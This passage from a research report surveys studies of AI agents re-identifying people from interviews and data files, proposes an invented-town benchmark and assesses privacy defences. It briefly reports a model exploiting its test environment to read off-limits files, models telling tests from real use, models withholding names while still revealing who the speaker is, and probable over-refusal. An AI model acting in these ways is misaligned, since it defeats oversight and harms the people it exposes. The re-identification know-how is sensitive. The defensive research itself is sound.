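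To show that G is below one in a million, a test would need about three million users without a match and no wrong names among them. With only 5,000 such users, the evidence supports 90 percent precision at this recall only if at least one target in 18 has a match, even assuming F is zero. The result does show that some people are unusually easy to recognise, since about 450 users with a match apparently scored higher than all 5,000 without one.

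### Larger pools of candidates

A bigger pool contains more people who resemble the target. Lermen and colleagues measured the effect of pool size by running their LinkedIn test on random subsets of the Hacker News accounts, each of which included the right account. The table shows recall at 90 percent precision, and the figures for a million and 100 million accounts are extrapolations.

| Accounts in the pool | Search, then reasoning (%) | Embedding search alone (%) |
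| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 82.0 | 74.0 |
| 1,000 | 68.3 | 47.6 |
| 10,000 | 63.2 | 40.3 |
| 89,000 | 55.2 | 26.6 |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1 | 12.1 |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4 | 0 |

For search followed by reasoning, the researchers fitted the line

recall = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(pool size)

so each tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine percentage points. The line is within four points of every measurement. The same approach gave about 35 percent recall among a million candidates in the Reddit test, but that line rests on only three pool sizes, the largest being 10,000. Lermen and colleagues call that extrapolation coarse and say to allow large margins of error.

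A line that fits small pools can predict very poorly for larger ones. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives the example of a technique that identifies 99 percent of people in a group of 100 and 80 percent in a group of 1,000. A straight line like the one above would predict 61 percent for a group of 10,000. The paper's model, which allows for a sudden drop, predicts 21 percent.

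How accuracy falls as the candidate pool grows depends on the kind of evidence. Rocher and colleagues estimate that identifying authors by writing style becomes much less accurate beyond 100 to 1,000 candidates, while the accuracy of face recognition declines very slowly. *Expanding the attack surface* found a slow decline for location and grocery-shopping data, best fitted by a cubic curve in the logarithm of the pool size rather than a straight line. Accuracy based on details in forum posts might follow either pattern.

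Rocher and colleagues also tested how well different curves predict results for larger groups. For machine-learning methods, their model was typically wrong by 10 percentage points when the full group was ten times the sample size, and by 23 points when it was 1,000 times the sample size. At ten times the sample size, an exponential curve was typically wrong by 18 points and a polynomial by 26.

A million accounts is roughly ten times 89,000, so the estimate of 45 percent could easily be wrong by 10 points or more. For 100 million accounts, which is about 1,000 times 89,000, an error of 23 points would be almost as large as the estimate for that size. The comparison is approximate because Rocher and colleagues measured how often the top match was right, whereas recall at a fixed precision also depends on the confidence scores.

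These extrapolations also assume that the target is always in the pool. An attacker who searches more accounts is more likely to include the right one, which raises p. But more accounts mean more lookalikes, which tends to lower T and raise G. Whether a bigger search improves precision depends on which effect is stronger, and we can't determine that from subsets that always contain the right account.

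### How far to trust an agent's confidence

An attacker who doesn't know the correct identities can only sort the proposed names by how confident the model seems. The models in *AgentDoxx* labelled each name with a confidence level. For six configurations, keeping only the names marked "High" or "Very High" raised precision from 18–45 percent to 89–97 percent.

Filtering did improve precision, but the low starting point makes the gain look larger than it is. The models could list several people for one interview, and at most one of them could be right. DeepSeek-V4 Flash listed 2,087 names for 822 interviews, so its precision before filtering was at most 39 percent. Some of the gain came from dropping the alternatives listed beside the model's main answer.

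A cut-off that works for one model can fail for another. For the six configurations, names marked "Very High" were correct 7 to 22 percentage points more often than those marked "High", so an attacker could accept both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, names marked "Very High" were correct 97 percent of the time and those marked "High" only 44 percent.

Even for one model, confidence labels can mean something different when its tools change. Without web search, Kimi K3 gave high-confidence names for 12.3 percent of interviews, down from 39.4 percent, and more than 93 percent of those names were still right. DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident. The share of its names labeled high-confidence rose from 15 to 60 percent, while the precision of its "Very High" names fell from 99 to 55 percent.

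Accuracy also depends on who is being identified. Across all configurations, 90 percent of the high-confidence names for professors were right, compared with 48 percent for actors. An attacker who tested a model on professors and then used it on actors would greatly overestimate its reliability.

Human reviewers can be overconfident as well. In the Google test, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 58 of the 173 matches they reviewed. Google confirmed only 16 of the 173, so at most 16 of the 58 high-confidence matches (28 percent) were confirmed.

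Lermen and colleagues tried ranking matches against each other instead of asking for separate confidence scores. A model compared two proposed matches at a time and chose the more plausible one, and a program converted these choices into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. In the Reddit test with comments split by date, ranking raised recall at 99 percent precision from about 20 percent to over a third. In the film test, it lowered recall from 3.1 to 0.7 percent, perhaps because a smaller model made the comparisons. The method needs many targets to compare, so it would not help someone trying to identify one person.

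Confidence labels do not solve the problem of rare matches either, because everyone in *AgentDoxx* could in principle be found. Suppose a model gives a correct high-confidence name for 37 percent of people and a wrong one for 2 percent, for a precision of 95 percent. If only one target in ten had a match, and the model also gave high-confidence names for 2 percent of the people without a match, its precision would fall to 65 percent.

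## Building a test with known answers

To mark an agent's answer, a scorer has to know who the person is. If someone is truly anonymous, the researchers don't know, and an agent that identifies them may already have harmed them. Lermen and colleagues observe that verified answers are hard to collect because of the same anonymity that makes the problem worth studying. For ethical reasons, they did not test truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts, and they could not confirm their matches for the Anthropic interviews.

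A data holder can help by keeping the true identities and checking the researchers' guesses against them, as Google did with its search data. Few researchers get this help. The rest have to test on people whose identities they already know, and every way of finding such people biases the result.

### Where verified answers come from

The Hacker News test relied on links that users had posted, so it probably overstates recall. These links also don't identify every correct match. Eight of the 987 LinkedIn profiles were linked to more than one Hacker News account, and the researchers found four more second accounts from evidence such as matching names and companies. If they overlooked any others, the test counted some correct matches as wrong. A single username left in the text after the identifiers are removed can also reveal the correct match.

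Splitting each person's posts into two sets produces known matches for thousands of people without anyone having to learn their names. But the two sets are more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate. Lermen and colleagues dropped 83 of about 15,000 users because the model refused to summarise their comments, which it flagged as inappropriate. That is too few to affect the overall score, but people who post such comments may have more reason than most to want a pseudonym.

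Synthetic text about real people, as in *AgentDoxx*, allows a test on the real web without exposing anyone's private words. But the text is biased, because the model that writes it includes hints at identifying details that someone who wanted to stay anonymous would try to leave out. The people also have to be public enough for the researchers to have facts to write about, so the tested models are more likely to have memorized facts about them.

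Volunteers can confirm facts that no outsider could check, and they can agree to the risk beforehand. Thees and colleagues recruited 43 volunteers for the Swiss location test. Recruiting is slow, so the groups are small, and a whistleblower is unlikely to sign up. Consent covers only the volunteer, but an agent exposes a stranger if it gets the name wrong, and may collect details about the volunteer's family and colleagues even if it gets the name right.

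Invented people avoid all these harms, and a researcher can know everything about them. But they leave no traces on the real web, so the researcher has to invent those too.

### Profiling volunteers by name

The largest set of facts that volunteers have checked comes from a study of a different task, collecting public information about a named person. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent for this task called IcebergExplorer and tested it on 30 researchers who agreed to take part, all first authors of papers at a recent computer science conference. The agent started with each person's full name and main affiliation, then searched in rounds, using what it had found to decide where to look next. People then checked every fact by hand.

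A second group of 30 volunteers came from more varied backgrounds and checked the facts about themselves. The table shows averages per person.

| Group | Who or what did the search | Facts found | Facts correct (%) | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | GPT-4o from memory | 3.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Researchers | GPT-4o with ordinary web search | 7.6 | 70.6 | 0.2 |
| Researchers | IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92.4 | 5.3 |
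| Researchers | IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93.1 | 20.9 |
| Researchers | IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79.2 | 13.5 |
| Researchers | Three doctoral students | 15.4 | 100 | 18.2 |
| Mixed volunteers | IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 67.8 | 92.3 | 6.0 |

The paper's abstract reports over 90 percent accuracy within 10 minutes for less than $3. GPT-4o reached that accuracy and speed with the researchers, although it refused 30 percent of the requests, and GPT-4.1 reached them with the mixed volunteers. But the paper gives the cost only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes per person.

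GPT-4.1's accuracy was 13 points higher in the second group. Both the people profiled and the checkers had changed, so the volunteers may have been easier to profile or more lenient than the annotators. The comparison with the students should also be treated with caution, because someone asked to profile a stranger may stop once the main facts are clear. Nobody had a complete list of the true facts about each person, so the study could measure how many of the reported facts were right but not how many true facts were missing.

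Chen and colleagues measured profiling, not re-identification, because their agent had the name from the start and could check each new page against it. The study does show how much else an agent can learn from a correct name, and how cheaply. In one case, the agent inferred a volunteer's weekly travel routine and the location of the family home from individually harmless posts.

### People who do not exist

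Selvam and Ghosh created *ProfileFoundry* to supply invented people for many kinds of test. Its fixed release contains 100,000 adults from eight countries, including 35,000 Americans. The records include names, birth dates, addresses, jobs and relatives. The program plans each household before creating its members, so spouses share an address and parents are older than their children. It also gives each person a history of events such as moves, marriages and job changes. A tester can use these details to create an outdated record of the right person, or a relative who could be mistaken for them.

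Selvam and Ghosh say that ProfileFoundry is not an accurate model of any population, a collection of written text or a formal guarantee of privacy. They recommend it for record-linkage experiments but not for simulating official population statistics. In the Indian data, for example, the share of people in one age band differs from the census by 12.4 percentage points. All 90,000 people from the five fully checked countries passed the project's consistency rules, but those rules come from the same project, and passing them is weak evidence of realism.

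Before using the release to test a quasi-identifier, a tester would have to move its 35,000 Americans into a few ZIP codes. If they are spread across the country's roughly 33,000 ZIP code areas, each area has about one of them, and the ZIP code alone would identify many people. Selvam and Ghosh name pseudopeople, which simulates American administrative records, as the closest population-scale alternative. Pseudopeople may suit file matching better, but it lacks the detailed personal histories that a test with written clues would need.

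### What developers test

AI developers usually publish a system card with a major model that describes its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, includes a revised test on "tracking and surveillance". Policy experts describe an imaginary user's aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user over several turns. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. In one conversation, Sonnet 5 drew up categories for profiling people but declined to apply them to social media posts.

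Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on tracking and surveillance when tested without a system prompt, the standing instructions a product gives a model. The system prompt used in Anthropic's consumer product helped close the gap.

These scores measure how often a model complies with a harmful request, not how well it can identify people. A model could refuse every such request and still be very good at naming strangers. That ability would matter if someone got past the refusals, or if the model linked records during a routine task, as some did in InferLink. Neither card appears to report how often the model can correctly name a private person.

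OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* describes filters that reduce the personal information in training data. Filtering may limit what a model remembers about private people, but it does not stop the model from searching the web, which GPT-5.6 Terra mainly relied on in *AgentDoxx*.

Researchers outside the companies have no common test either. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI for investigations that use public information and found no standard open benchmark for comparing such systems. More than twenty of the studies raised concerns about invented answers, but only one measured how often a complete system for this work produced them.

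### A proposed design

The following design is this report's own proposal. It repeats Sweeney's experiment with invented people and adds a small web that the researchers control.

The researchers invent a town of 50,000 adults, with ten postcodes grouped into two districts. A register lists 40,000 of them by name, birth date, sex and postcode. Each of those 40,000 also appears on at least one page of a sealed web, which only the test's search tool can reach. The sealed web contains staff lists, club newsletters, local news and similar pages. The other 10,000 adults appear in neither the register nor the sealed web.

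The de-identified file contains 1,000 records drawn at random from listed people and 1,000 from unlisted people. It comes in three versions, all of which include sex. The first adds full birth date and postcode, the second adds month and year of birth and postcode, and the third adds year of birth and district.

If the 40,000 listed people are spread evenly over sixty birth years, the researchers can predict how an exact join will perform. Let x be the number of listed people divided by the number of possible combinations. The join gives a name only when exactly one register entry fits, so the expected results are approximately:

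listed people named correctly = e^(−x)

unlisted people given someone else's name = x × e^(−x)

guessing ceiling = (1 − e^(−x)) / x

| Details besides sex | Possible combinations | Listed people named correctly (%) | Unlisted people misnamed (%) | Guessing ceiling for listed people (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full birth date, postcode | 438,000 | 91.3 | 8.3 | 95.6 |
| Month and year of birth, postcode | 14,400 | 6.2 | 17.3 | 33.8 |
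| Year of birth, district | 240 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The test needs unlisted people because it would find no errors without them. A listed person's own entry always fits, and the join returns no name if a second entry also fits. With only the month and year of birth, the join gives wrong names to almost three unlisted people for every listed person it names correctly. Once the researchers have measured the error rates in both groups, they can use the precision formula to estimate performance when matches are rarer. Even if none of 1,000 unlisted people gets a wrong name, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 0.3 percent.

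The town built for the test should have an uneven spread of ages and postcodes, as real towns do. The researchers would then count the combinations in the register instead of using the formulas.

Testers would try to identify the same 2,000 people in four ways, starting with the exact join. If its results differ from the count, there is a mistake in the data. Next, an agent receives the file and the register but cannot search the web. It should match the join's score. It may score higher by guessing when several people fit, but guessing will also make it misname more of the unlisted people.

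A third run gives the agent one record at a time and access to the sealed web, but not the register. Any drop in its score from the second run shows how much harder the task is when the agent has to find candidates itself. The researchers should record which details appear beside each person's name on the pages, so that they can tell whether a failed search could have succeeded.

The last agent has a record but no files or search tool, so it should do no better than chance. If the most common name in the town belongs to eight of the 40,000 listed people, an agent that always gave that name would be right 0.02 percent of the time. Even three correct answers for the 1,000 listed people would suggest that something had gone wrong.

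As with the Cambridge list, a score clearly above the guessing ceiling suggests that the agent used other clues. For example, the file might list people in the same order as the register, letting an agent match them by position. With the month and year of birth, a score could exceed the ceiling of 33.8 percent by about three points through luck, but a score of 40 percent would need another explanation.

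In a second stage, each record could include a short paragraph about the person's job and past. The researchers can count how many people in their town fit that paragraph and recalculate the ceiling to include those clues. Nobody can do the same count for real people and an interview.

This design can show which step fails and how errors change as a file becomes less detailed. Because the sealed web would be much smaller and tidier than the real one, finding out how many real people an agent could identify would still take a study with volunteers on the open web.

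### Memory, repetition and records of the search

Tests with real people need a run without tools to measure how well a model can identify them from its training alone. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) describes how Claude named the journalist Kelsey Piper from a short unpublished passage. When Piper tried a friend's private message, the model instead named two of the friend's close friends, both of whom had published more. A scorer should record such near misses separately, because they reveal a person's social circle even though the name is wrong.

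Invented people solve this problem only until the researchers publish their town, because later models may train on it. Each round of testing therefore needs a new town. Some invented people will resemble real ones by accident. Selvam and Ghosh compared their 100,000 invented people with a list of about 684,000 notable people, using names together with birth years or birthplaces, and found 342 possible coincidences. The researchers should replace any such people before the test. They should also ask the agent for the page or register entry behind each answer, because invented people can have namesakes. In *ProfileFoundry*, seven combinations of name and birth date are repeated.

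A human baseline shows what the agent adds. A few people with the skills of the regulators' "motivated intruder" should get the same records, sealed web and time limit as the agent, and the same reward for abstaining when nobody matches a record. The task must also be realistic. Palmieri and colleagues describe a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge on which GPT-4o scored 91 percent and human experts averaged 72 percent. But in another study that copied analysts' actual work, no model met the analysts' standards on the more complex tasks.

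Agents can give different answers to the same question, so one run is not enough. At $2 an attempt, running the search agent once over 2,000 people and three versions of the file would cost $12,000. Running every record once and repeating a random 200 of them five times would cost less than repeating the full run. The researchers should also build several towns, since the Netflix experiment showed that an agent's results can vary widely from one pool to another.

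The log should include every query, every page the agent opened and the moment the right name first appeared, as well as the final answer. In *AgentDoxx*, some models instructed to protect privacy named nobody, yet they retrieved the speaker's name in up to 62 percent of interviews. A scorer who read only the answers would have concluded that these models had not found anyone.

The answer key should be on a separate machine from the agent. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read off-limits files. Models may also detect that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal workings could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. A model that detects that the town is invented might name people more readily than in real use, so the researchers should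 report refusals separately from failed searches.

### Ethics review and publication

Even a test with invented people needs an ethics review if human participants provide the baseline, and a study with real volunteers needs a much fuller one. Chen and colleagues obtained approval from their university's review board and explained the risks beforehand, yet the volunteer whose travel routine their agent inferred was deeply shocked. Volunteers should know that an agent may combine facts in ways they do not expect, and they should be able to see the results, withdraw and have their data deleted. Researchers also need rules for information about other people the agent comes across. Chen and colleagues removed or generalised these people's identifying details.

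Researchers have generally withheld the parts of their work that someone could reuse against real people. Chen and colleagues, for example, avoided step-by-step guides. Withholding material makes the results harder to check, as with the Hacker News test. With an invented town, researchers can publish more, including the population, the three files, the scoring program and, once testing is over, the answer key. They should still withhold the agent's instructions and full search logs, which could help someone find real people. An independent group could run the withheld agent on a new town and publish only the scores.

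## Defences and what they leave exposed

A data holder can make a record harder to trace by removing details or making them less precise. With a table, the holder can then count how many rows still share the same values. Text can't be checked this way, so researchers test defences for text by having agents try to re-identify people from the edited text.

### Less precise tables

Replacing a birth date with a year of birth merges 365 values into one, so about 365 times as many people share each value. Shortening a postcode similarly merges neighbouring areas. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes insurance claims data released for a contest. The data gave only ten-year intervals, each covering about 3,650 birth dates, while California's voter list has full birth dates.

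Some rows still stand out after this. In the children's hospital with one patient over forty-five, a ten-year age band would single out that patient as surely as an exact age. The holder can suppress the value by leaving it blank, or drop the row. A blank age fits everyone, so the patient's anonymity set grows to include all patients who share the remaining details. But suppression removes the details that research on unusual patients needs most.

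The US Safe Harbor standard mostly requires data holders to remove fields or make them less precise. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's guide, explains that they must remove 18 listed identifiers, including names, street addresses, full birth dates, and dates of admission and discharge. They may keep sex, ethnicity and ages under 90, as well as the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. Regulators first decided to ban three-digit codes but changed their minds after public comments, according to *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*.

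The population minimum keeps most anonymity sets large. If 20,000 people are divided evenly among 78 birth years and two sexes, about 128 share each combination. With full birth dates instead of birth years, about 70 percent would share their combination with no one else. *The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics* cites an analysis that found only 0.04 percent of the population to be unique on a set of fields that complied with Safe Harbor.

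The same Canadian study shows how a series of values can undo this protection. A large share of Montreal residents could be singled out by the postcodes where they had lived over time, even when the data omitted sex and gave less precise birth dates. This is because few people who share a postcode have also moved between the same places in the same order.

Safe Harbor also lets data holders keep any field that is not on its list, unless they actually know that the remaining information could identify someone. In the Californian pollution study, researchers used two such fields, the number of rooms in a house and its year of construction, to identify a quarter of the participants in one neighbourhood.

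### Why k-anonymity does not carry over to text

A k-anonymity guarantee has the same weakness, because it covers only the columns the data holder chose. Suppose a hospital makes a table 5-anonymous for birth year, sex and ZIP code but leaves in a column for occupation. If one group of five includes a single beekeeper, anyone who knows the beekeeper was a patient can pick out the row. The hospital can add occupation to the chosen columns, but another column may cause the same problem. And if all five patients in a group have the same diagnosis, an attacker learns it without knowing which row belongs to whom.

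Text has no columns, so a publisher can't choose which ones form the quasi-identifier. A publisher of interviews could treat every detail as part of it, but then each interview would have to share all its details with at least k − 1 others. Interviews rarely overlap that much, so the publisher would have to delete most of what people said. The Netflix ratings posed the same problem.

### What differential privacy guarantees

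Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. A method is ε-differentially private if the following holds for any two data sets that differ by one person and for any set of possible results S:

P(result is in S, with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result is in S, without the person)

The same must hold with the two data sets swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including someone's data can make a given result at most about 11 percent more likely.

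Differential privacy works well for statistics. Adding one patient changes a count of flu cases by at most one, and random noise with an average size of 1/ε hides the change. At ε = 0.1, the published count is off by ten on average, which hardly matters if the true count is 20,000. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, so nobody has to decide which fields form the quasi-identifier.

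An interview is harder to protect because everything in it comes from one person. A strong guarantee would require the published text to be almost equally likely whoever had spoken, so it could contain almost nothing that the speaker said. Some tools therefore apply the guarantee to one word at a time, with a much larger ε. Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested one such tool, DP-MLM, in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, with ε between 10 and 140 per word. Even at ε = 10, a given replacement can be about 22,000 times as likely for one original word as for another, and the limit loosens further with every word in the text. The formal guarantee is so weak at these settings that any protection comes mainly from how much the wording changes.

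### Masking tools

Publishers of large text collections more often use software to mask names and other identifiers. In April, OpenAI (2026) released a free masking model called Privacy Filter that is small enough to run on a laptop. It marks personal names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. On a synthetic multilingual benchmark, it found 98 percent of the text it should have marked.

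Privacy Filter did worse in a test that varied the words around a personal detail. It found 86 percent of what it should have when a phrase such as "this is my home landline number" came before the detail, and 58 percent when the detail appeared alone. Addresses were the hardest category, and it found only 41 percent of their text even when such a phrase came first.

Masking tools can also fail on text unlike their training data. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test on nursing notes in which a trained model found 39 percent of the names, while tools that look words up in dictionaries found 97 percent.

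Even a masking tool that made no mistakes would leave many clues. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter does not guarantee anonymity and often preserves context that is not strongly linked to a person. A sentence about an unusual research project or a change of career may contain nothing from the eight categories it masks, yet can give an agent what it needs for a search.

### What agents find in defended interviews

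*AgentDoxx* measured how much such clues reveal by applying several defences to 143 of its synthetic interviews and running 12 model configurations on each version. The table shows the average and highest accuracy among the 12.

| Defence | Characters changed (%) | Mean accuracy (%) | Best configuration (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 75.1 | 97.2 |
| Named entities masked | 0.42 | 62.0 | 85.3 |
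| Named entities masked, text paraphrased | 1.50 | 45.9 | 65.7 |
| Learned spans redacted | 2.64 | 35.1 | 55.9 |
| False details inserted | 0.85 | 34.2 | 56.6 |
| Privacy instruction to the model | 0 | 21.6 | 58.0 |

These rates are much higher than they would be for all 822 interviews, because the sample includes only interviews that at least one of the 12 configurations had already solved. The five best configurations solved 47 to 48 percent of the full set but 95 to 97 percent of the undefended sample. The table is therefore better for comparing defences than for estimating risk. It may also slightly overstate how well every defence works. If the undefended scores come from the original runs, some of the drop would have appeared on a rerun without any defence, because an agent does not always find the same person twice.

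The researchers masked the interviews with Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that looks for categories such as names, places and dates. They report that at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3 percent of the masked interviews. Kimi K3 alone reached 85.3 percent, so the true share may well be higher, because any speaker that only another model identified would add to it. With false details inserted, the best model identified 56.6 percent of speakers, but at least one model succeeded for 69 percent.

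Paraphrasing the masked text helped because it removed distinctive wording, but it left in the facts of the person's career. The two most effective changes targeted those facts.

For the learned spans, the researchers gave a larger model the interviews and records of earlier attacks, including the agents' searches and findings, and it marked the passages that had given people away. They then trained a small open-weight model to find such passages from the text alone. Training raised the share of the small model's marked text that overlapped with the larger model's choices from 20 to 77 percent. Part of its advantage over Presidio comes from removing about six times as much text. When the researchers paraphrased the learned spans instead of deleting them, mean accuracy was 48.4 percent, slightly worse than masking and paraphrasing the whole interview, though fewer characters were changed.

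Of all the changes to the text, inserting false details left the models with the lowest mean accuracy, and no model could identify the speaker in 44 of the 143 interviews. However, the researchers knew what to replace because they already had a list of true facts about each person. The method also makes the interviews less accurate as research data, and a false employer or city could lead an agent to an unrelated real person.

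### Keeping the text useful

Deleting the whole interview would reduce re-identification accuracy to zero, so it also matters how much useful information a defence leaves. Li and colleagues measured both on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews. An agent had previously matched each one to a person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors.

Their own method, AURA, starts with a model that searches the web and lists details in the interview that could help identify the speaker. A second model rewrites the text until it can no longer infer those details or reaches a set number of rounds. AURA then returns to the original and replaces only the passages the rewriting changed. It generates several versions and chooses mainly by how little they reveal, breaking ties by how much useful content is left.

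To measure how useful the defended text remained, the researchers paired facts about each speaker with points from the interview, such as a profession and a complaint about AI. They then checked how many of the 4,758 pairs a model could still recover from that text. The table shows how many of the 53 speakers each of three agents identified, and the share of pairs the model recovered.

| Defence | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Pairs recovered (%) |
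| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presidio masking | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6 |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5 |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0 |
| Earlier method of repeated rewriting | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3 |
| AURA, fixed list of attributes | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7 |
| AURA, details chosen for each interview | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0 |
| DP-MLM, ε = 140 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3 |
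| DP-MLM, ε = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The two versions of AURA in the table used the same model, GPT-4.1, and kept almost the same amount of useful information. One looked only for eight standard attributes, including age, occupation and place of birth, while the other also looked for details specific to each interview. The agents identified far fewer people from the second version's output, which is good evidence that a fixed list misses important clues.

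Detailed rewriting instructions protected people less than short ones, probably because they also told the model what to preserve. At its weakest setting, DP-MLM kept less information than AURA, yet the agents identified more people from its output than from the output of AURA's better version.

AURA mostly removed information about the speakers. With the fixed list, a model could recover 95 percent of the points people had made but only 75 percent of the facts about them. This loss is acceptable for a study of what people think of AI, but less so for one that compares the views of different professions.

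The sample is small. When an open-weight model did the rewriting, AURA kept 76 percent of the pairs and GPT-5.4-mini identified seven of the 53 speakers, which is consistent with a true identification rate of about 7 to 25 percent. The speakers' identities also came from earlier matches that nobody had confirmed with them. A publisher cannot recall text once people have copied it, so a defence that works against these three agents may fail against later ones.

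### Instructions not to identify anyone

The privacy condition of *AgentDoxx* kept the same interviews and the usual request to name the speaker, but added an instruction not to identify anyone. Two configurations, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra at high effort, never gave the right name. GPT-5 Mini at its lowest effort barely changed, falling from 61.5 to 58.0 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick rose from 42.7 to 47.6 percent.

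Models had often found the speaker's name even when they withheld it. Of the 1,716 answers from the 12 configurations, 989 named nobody. In 37 percent of these, the speaker's name had appeared in the search results. In 58 percent, the model still described the person, for example by giving their occupation, employer and research field. One answer withheld a researcher's name but gave the field, two institutions and an unusual type of post, which together would have been enough to identify the researcher through an ordinary web search.

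Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra were the two configurations that never gave the right name. In answers where they withheld a name, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the speaker 99 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 6 percent. A company that stores its agents' searches would also keep any names those searches found.

Instructions worked better in InferLink, the test from *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* in which one person appears in two small tables. The researchers told the models not to link records through shared fields, to refuse requests to identify a particular person, and to offer overall statistics instead. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model linked the person's records, before and after these instructions.

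| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary analysis | 40 → 5 | 13 → 0 | 77 → 7 |
| Find any overlap | 48 → 7 | 85 → 0 | 92 → 7 |
| Find a named target | 72 → 20 | 85 → 2 | 98 → 3 |

The instruction lowered the models' average task scores on ordinary analysis by 0.05 to 0.10 out of 1, which seems a reasonable loss for a company that never wanted the records linked. When the models were asked to find a named target, Claude 4.5's score fell from 0.99 to 0.45, while GPT-5's fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. Some of Claude's drop may reflect refusals that the instruction called for. But GPT-5 linked almost nobody and still completed most of the work, so Claude probably refused more than it needed to.

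An instruction of this kind protects people only if whoever runs the agent chooses to include it. It can stop a company's agent from linking customers by accident, but an attacker would leave it out.

### Refusals and monitoring by developers

Developers can watch for misuse on their own services and train models to refuse, but Li and colleagues saw no refusals in the 2,862 attacks they ran with models from OpenAI and Google.

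Refusing is harder for a model when a program splits the work into small steps. Chen and colleagues added a privacy instruction to IcebergExplorer, their agent for profiling named people, and tested four models at four stages of the work. The models almost never refused, except for GPT-4o, which refused in 7 percent of cases at the reasoning stage. In InferLink, by contrast, the model could see both tables and what the user wanted. A model given only a web page and a request to list its facts has much less evidence of a privacy risk. The two studies also used different models, which may explain some of the gap.

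Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting misuse because their method consists of summarising profiles, searching for similar ones and ranking the results, which recruiters and researchers also ask for every day. A provider could look for the whole sequence instead of judging each request separately. That might catch an account that repeats it for thousands of people, but someone trying to unmask one former partner would be much harder to notice.

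A provider cannot monitor requests or add a privacy instruction when people run a model on their own computers. Two of the five most accurate configurations in *AgentDoxx*, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, are open-weight models that anyone with the necessary hardware can run this way. The agent would still need a search service, which could limit or monitor its queries, but these two models could name some of the speakers from memory alone.

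### Leaving less to find

Governments and websites can also reduce the information available for matching. Two files can be matched on a field only at the precision of the less detailed file, so if a voter list gives only the year of birth, a full birth date in a leaked hospital file helps no more than the year would. Making a register less precise therefore also protects people in other files that are already public. Britain's public register of company directors, for example, has shown only the month and year of birth since 2015, although older filings can still contain the full date.

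Many American states already leave full birth dates out of the voter files they release. Reducing the detail further would make it harder for campaigns, journalists and researchers to tell voters apart.

Data brokers are another source, and Sweeney's team used one to name participants in the Personal Genome Project. California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, lets residents send a single deletion request to every registered broker. The state opened its request system in January 2026, and the law required brokers to start processing requests that August and to check for new ones at least every 45 days. The law does not cover public records such as voter files, nor does it cover employers' staff pages or personal websites. Agents used such pages to identify people from interviews, so the law probably protects better against file matching than against agents on the open web.

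Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit scraping, or automated copying, by restricting how fast programs can request user data, detecting scrapers and limiting bulk downloads. These measures would make it harder to collect 89,000 accounts for a closed-world search. They would do much less against an agent that reads a few pages about one person, as a human visitor might.

American law only partly helps websites prevent scraping. In 2022, a federal appeals court held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* that scraping public pages probably does not break the federal anti-hacking law. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, so sites can still try to enforce their terms.

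Organisations that publish pages about people can remove some clues. Chen and colleagues recommend using initials in award announcements where full names are unnecessary, not linking a person's profiles without permission, and deleting hidden data from files. Of 49 PDF documents their agent collected, 15 revealed who had created them, and seven of 49 images still contained hidden data, sometimes including a location.

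Individuals have fewer options. The researchers tried adding text to personal pages to distract an agent or feed it false facts, but this worked in less than 1 percent of cases. Formal deletion requests were more successful. The researchers helped volunteers send them to publishers and platforms, using the agent's report as evidence, and got the original pages and later copies removed. But removing a page does not erase what a model has already learned from it.
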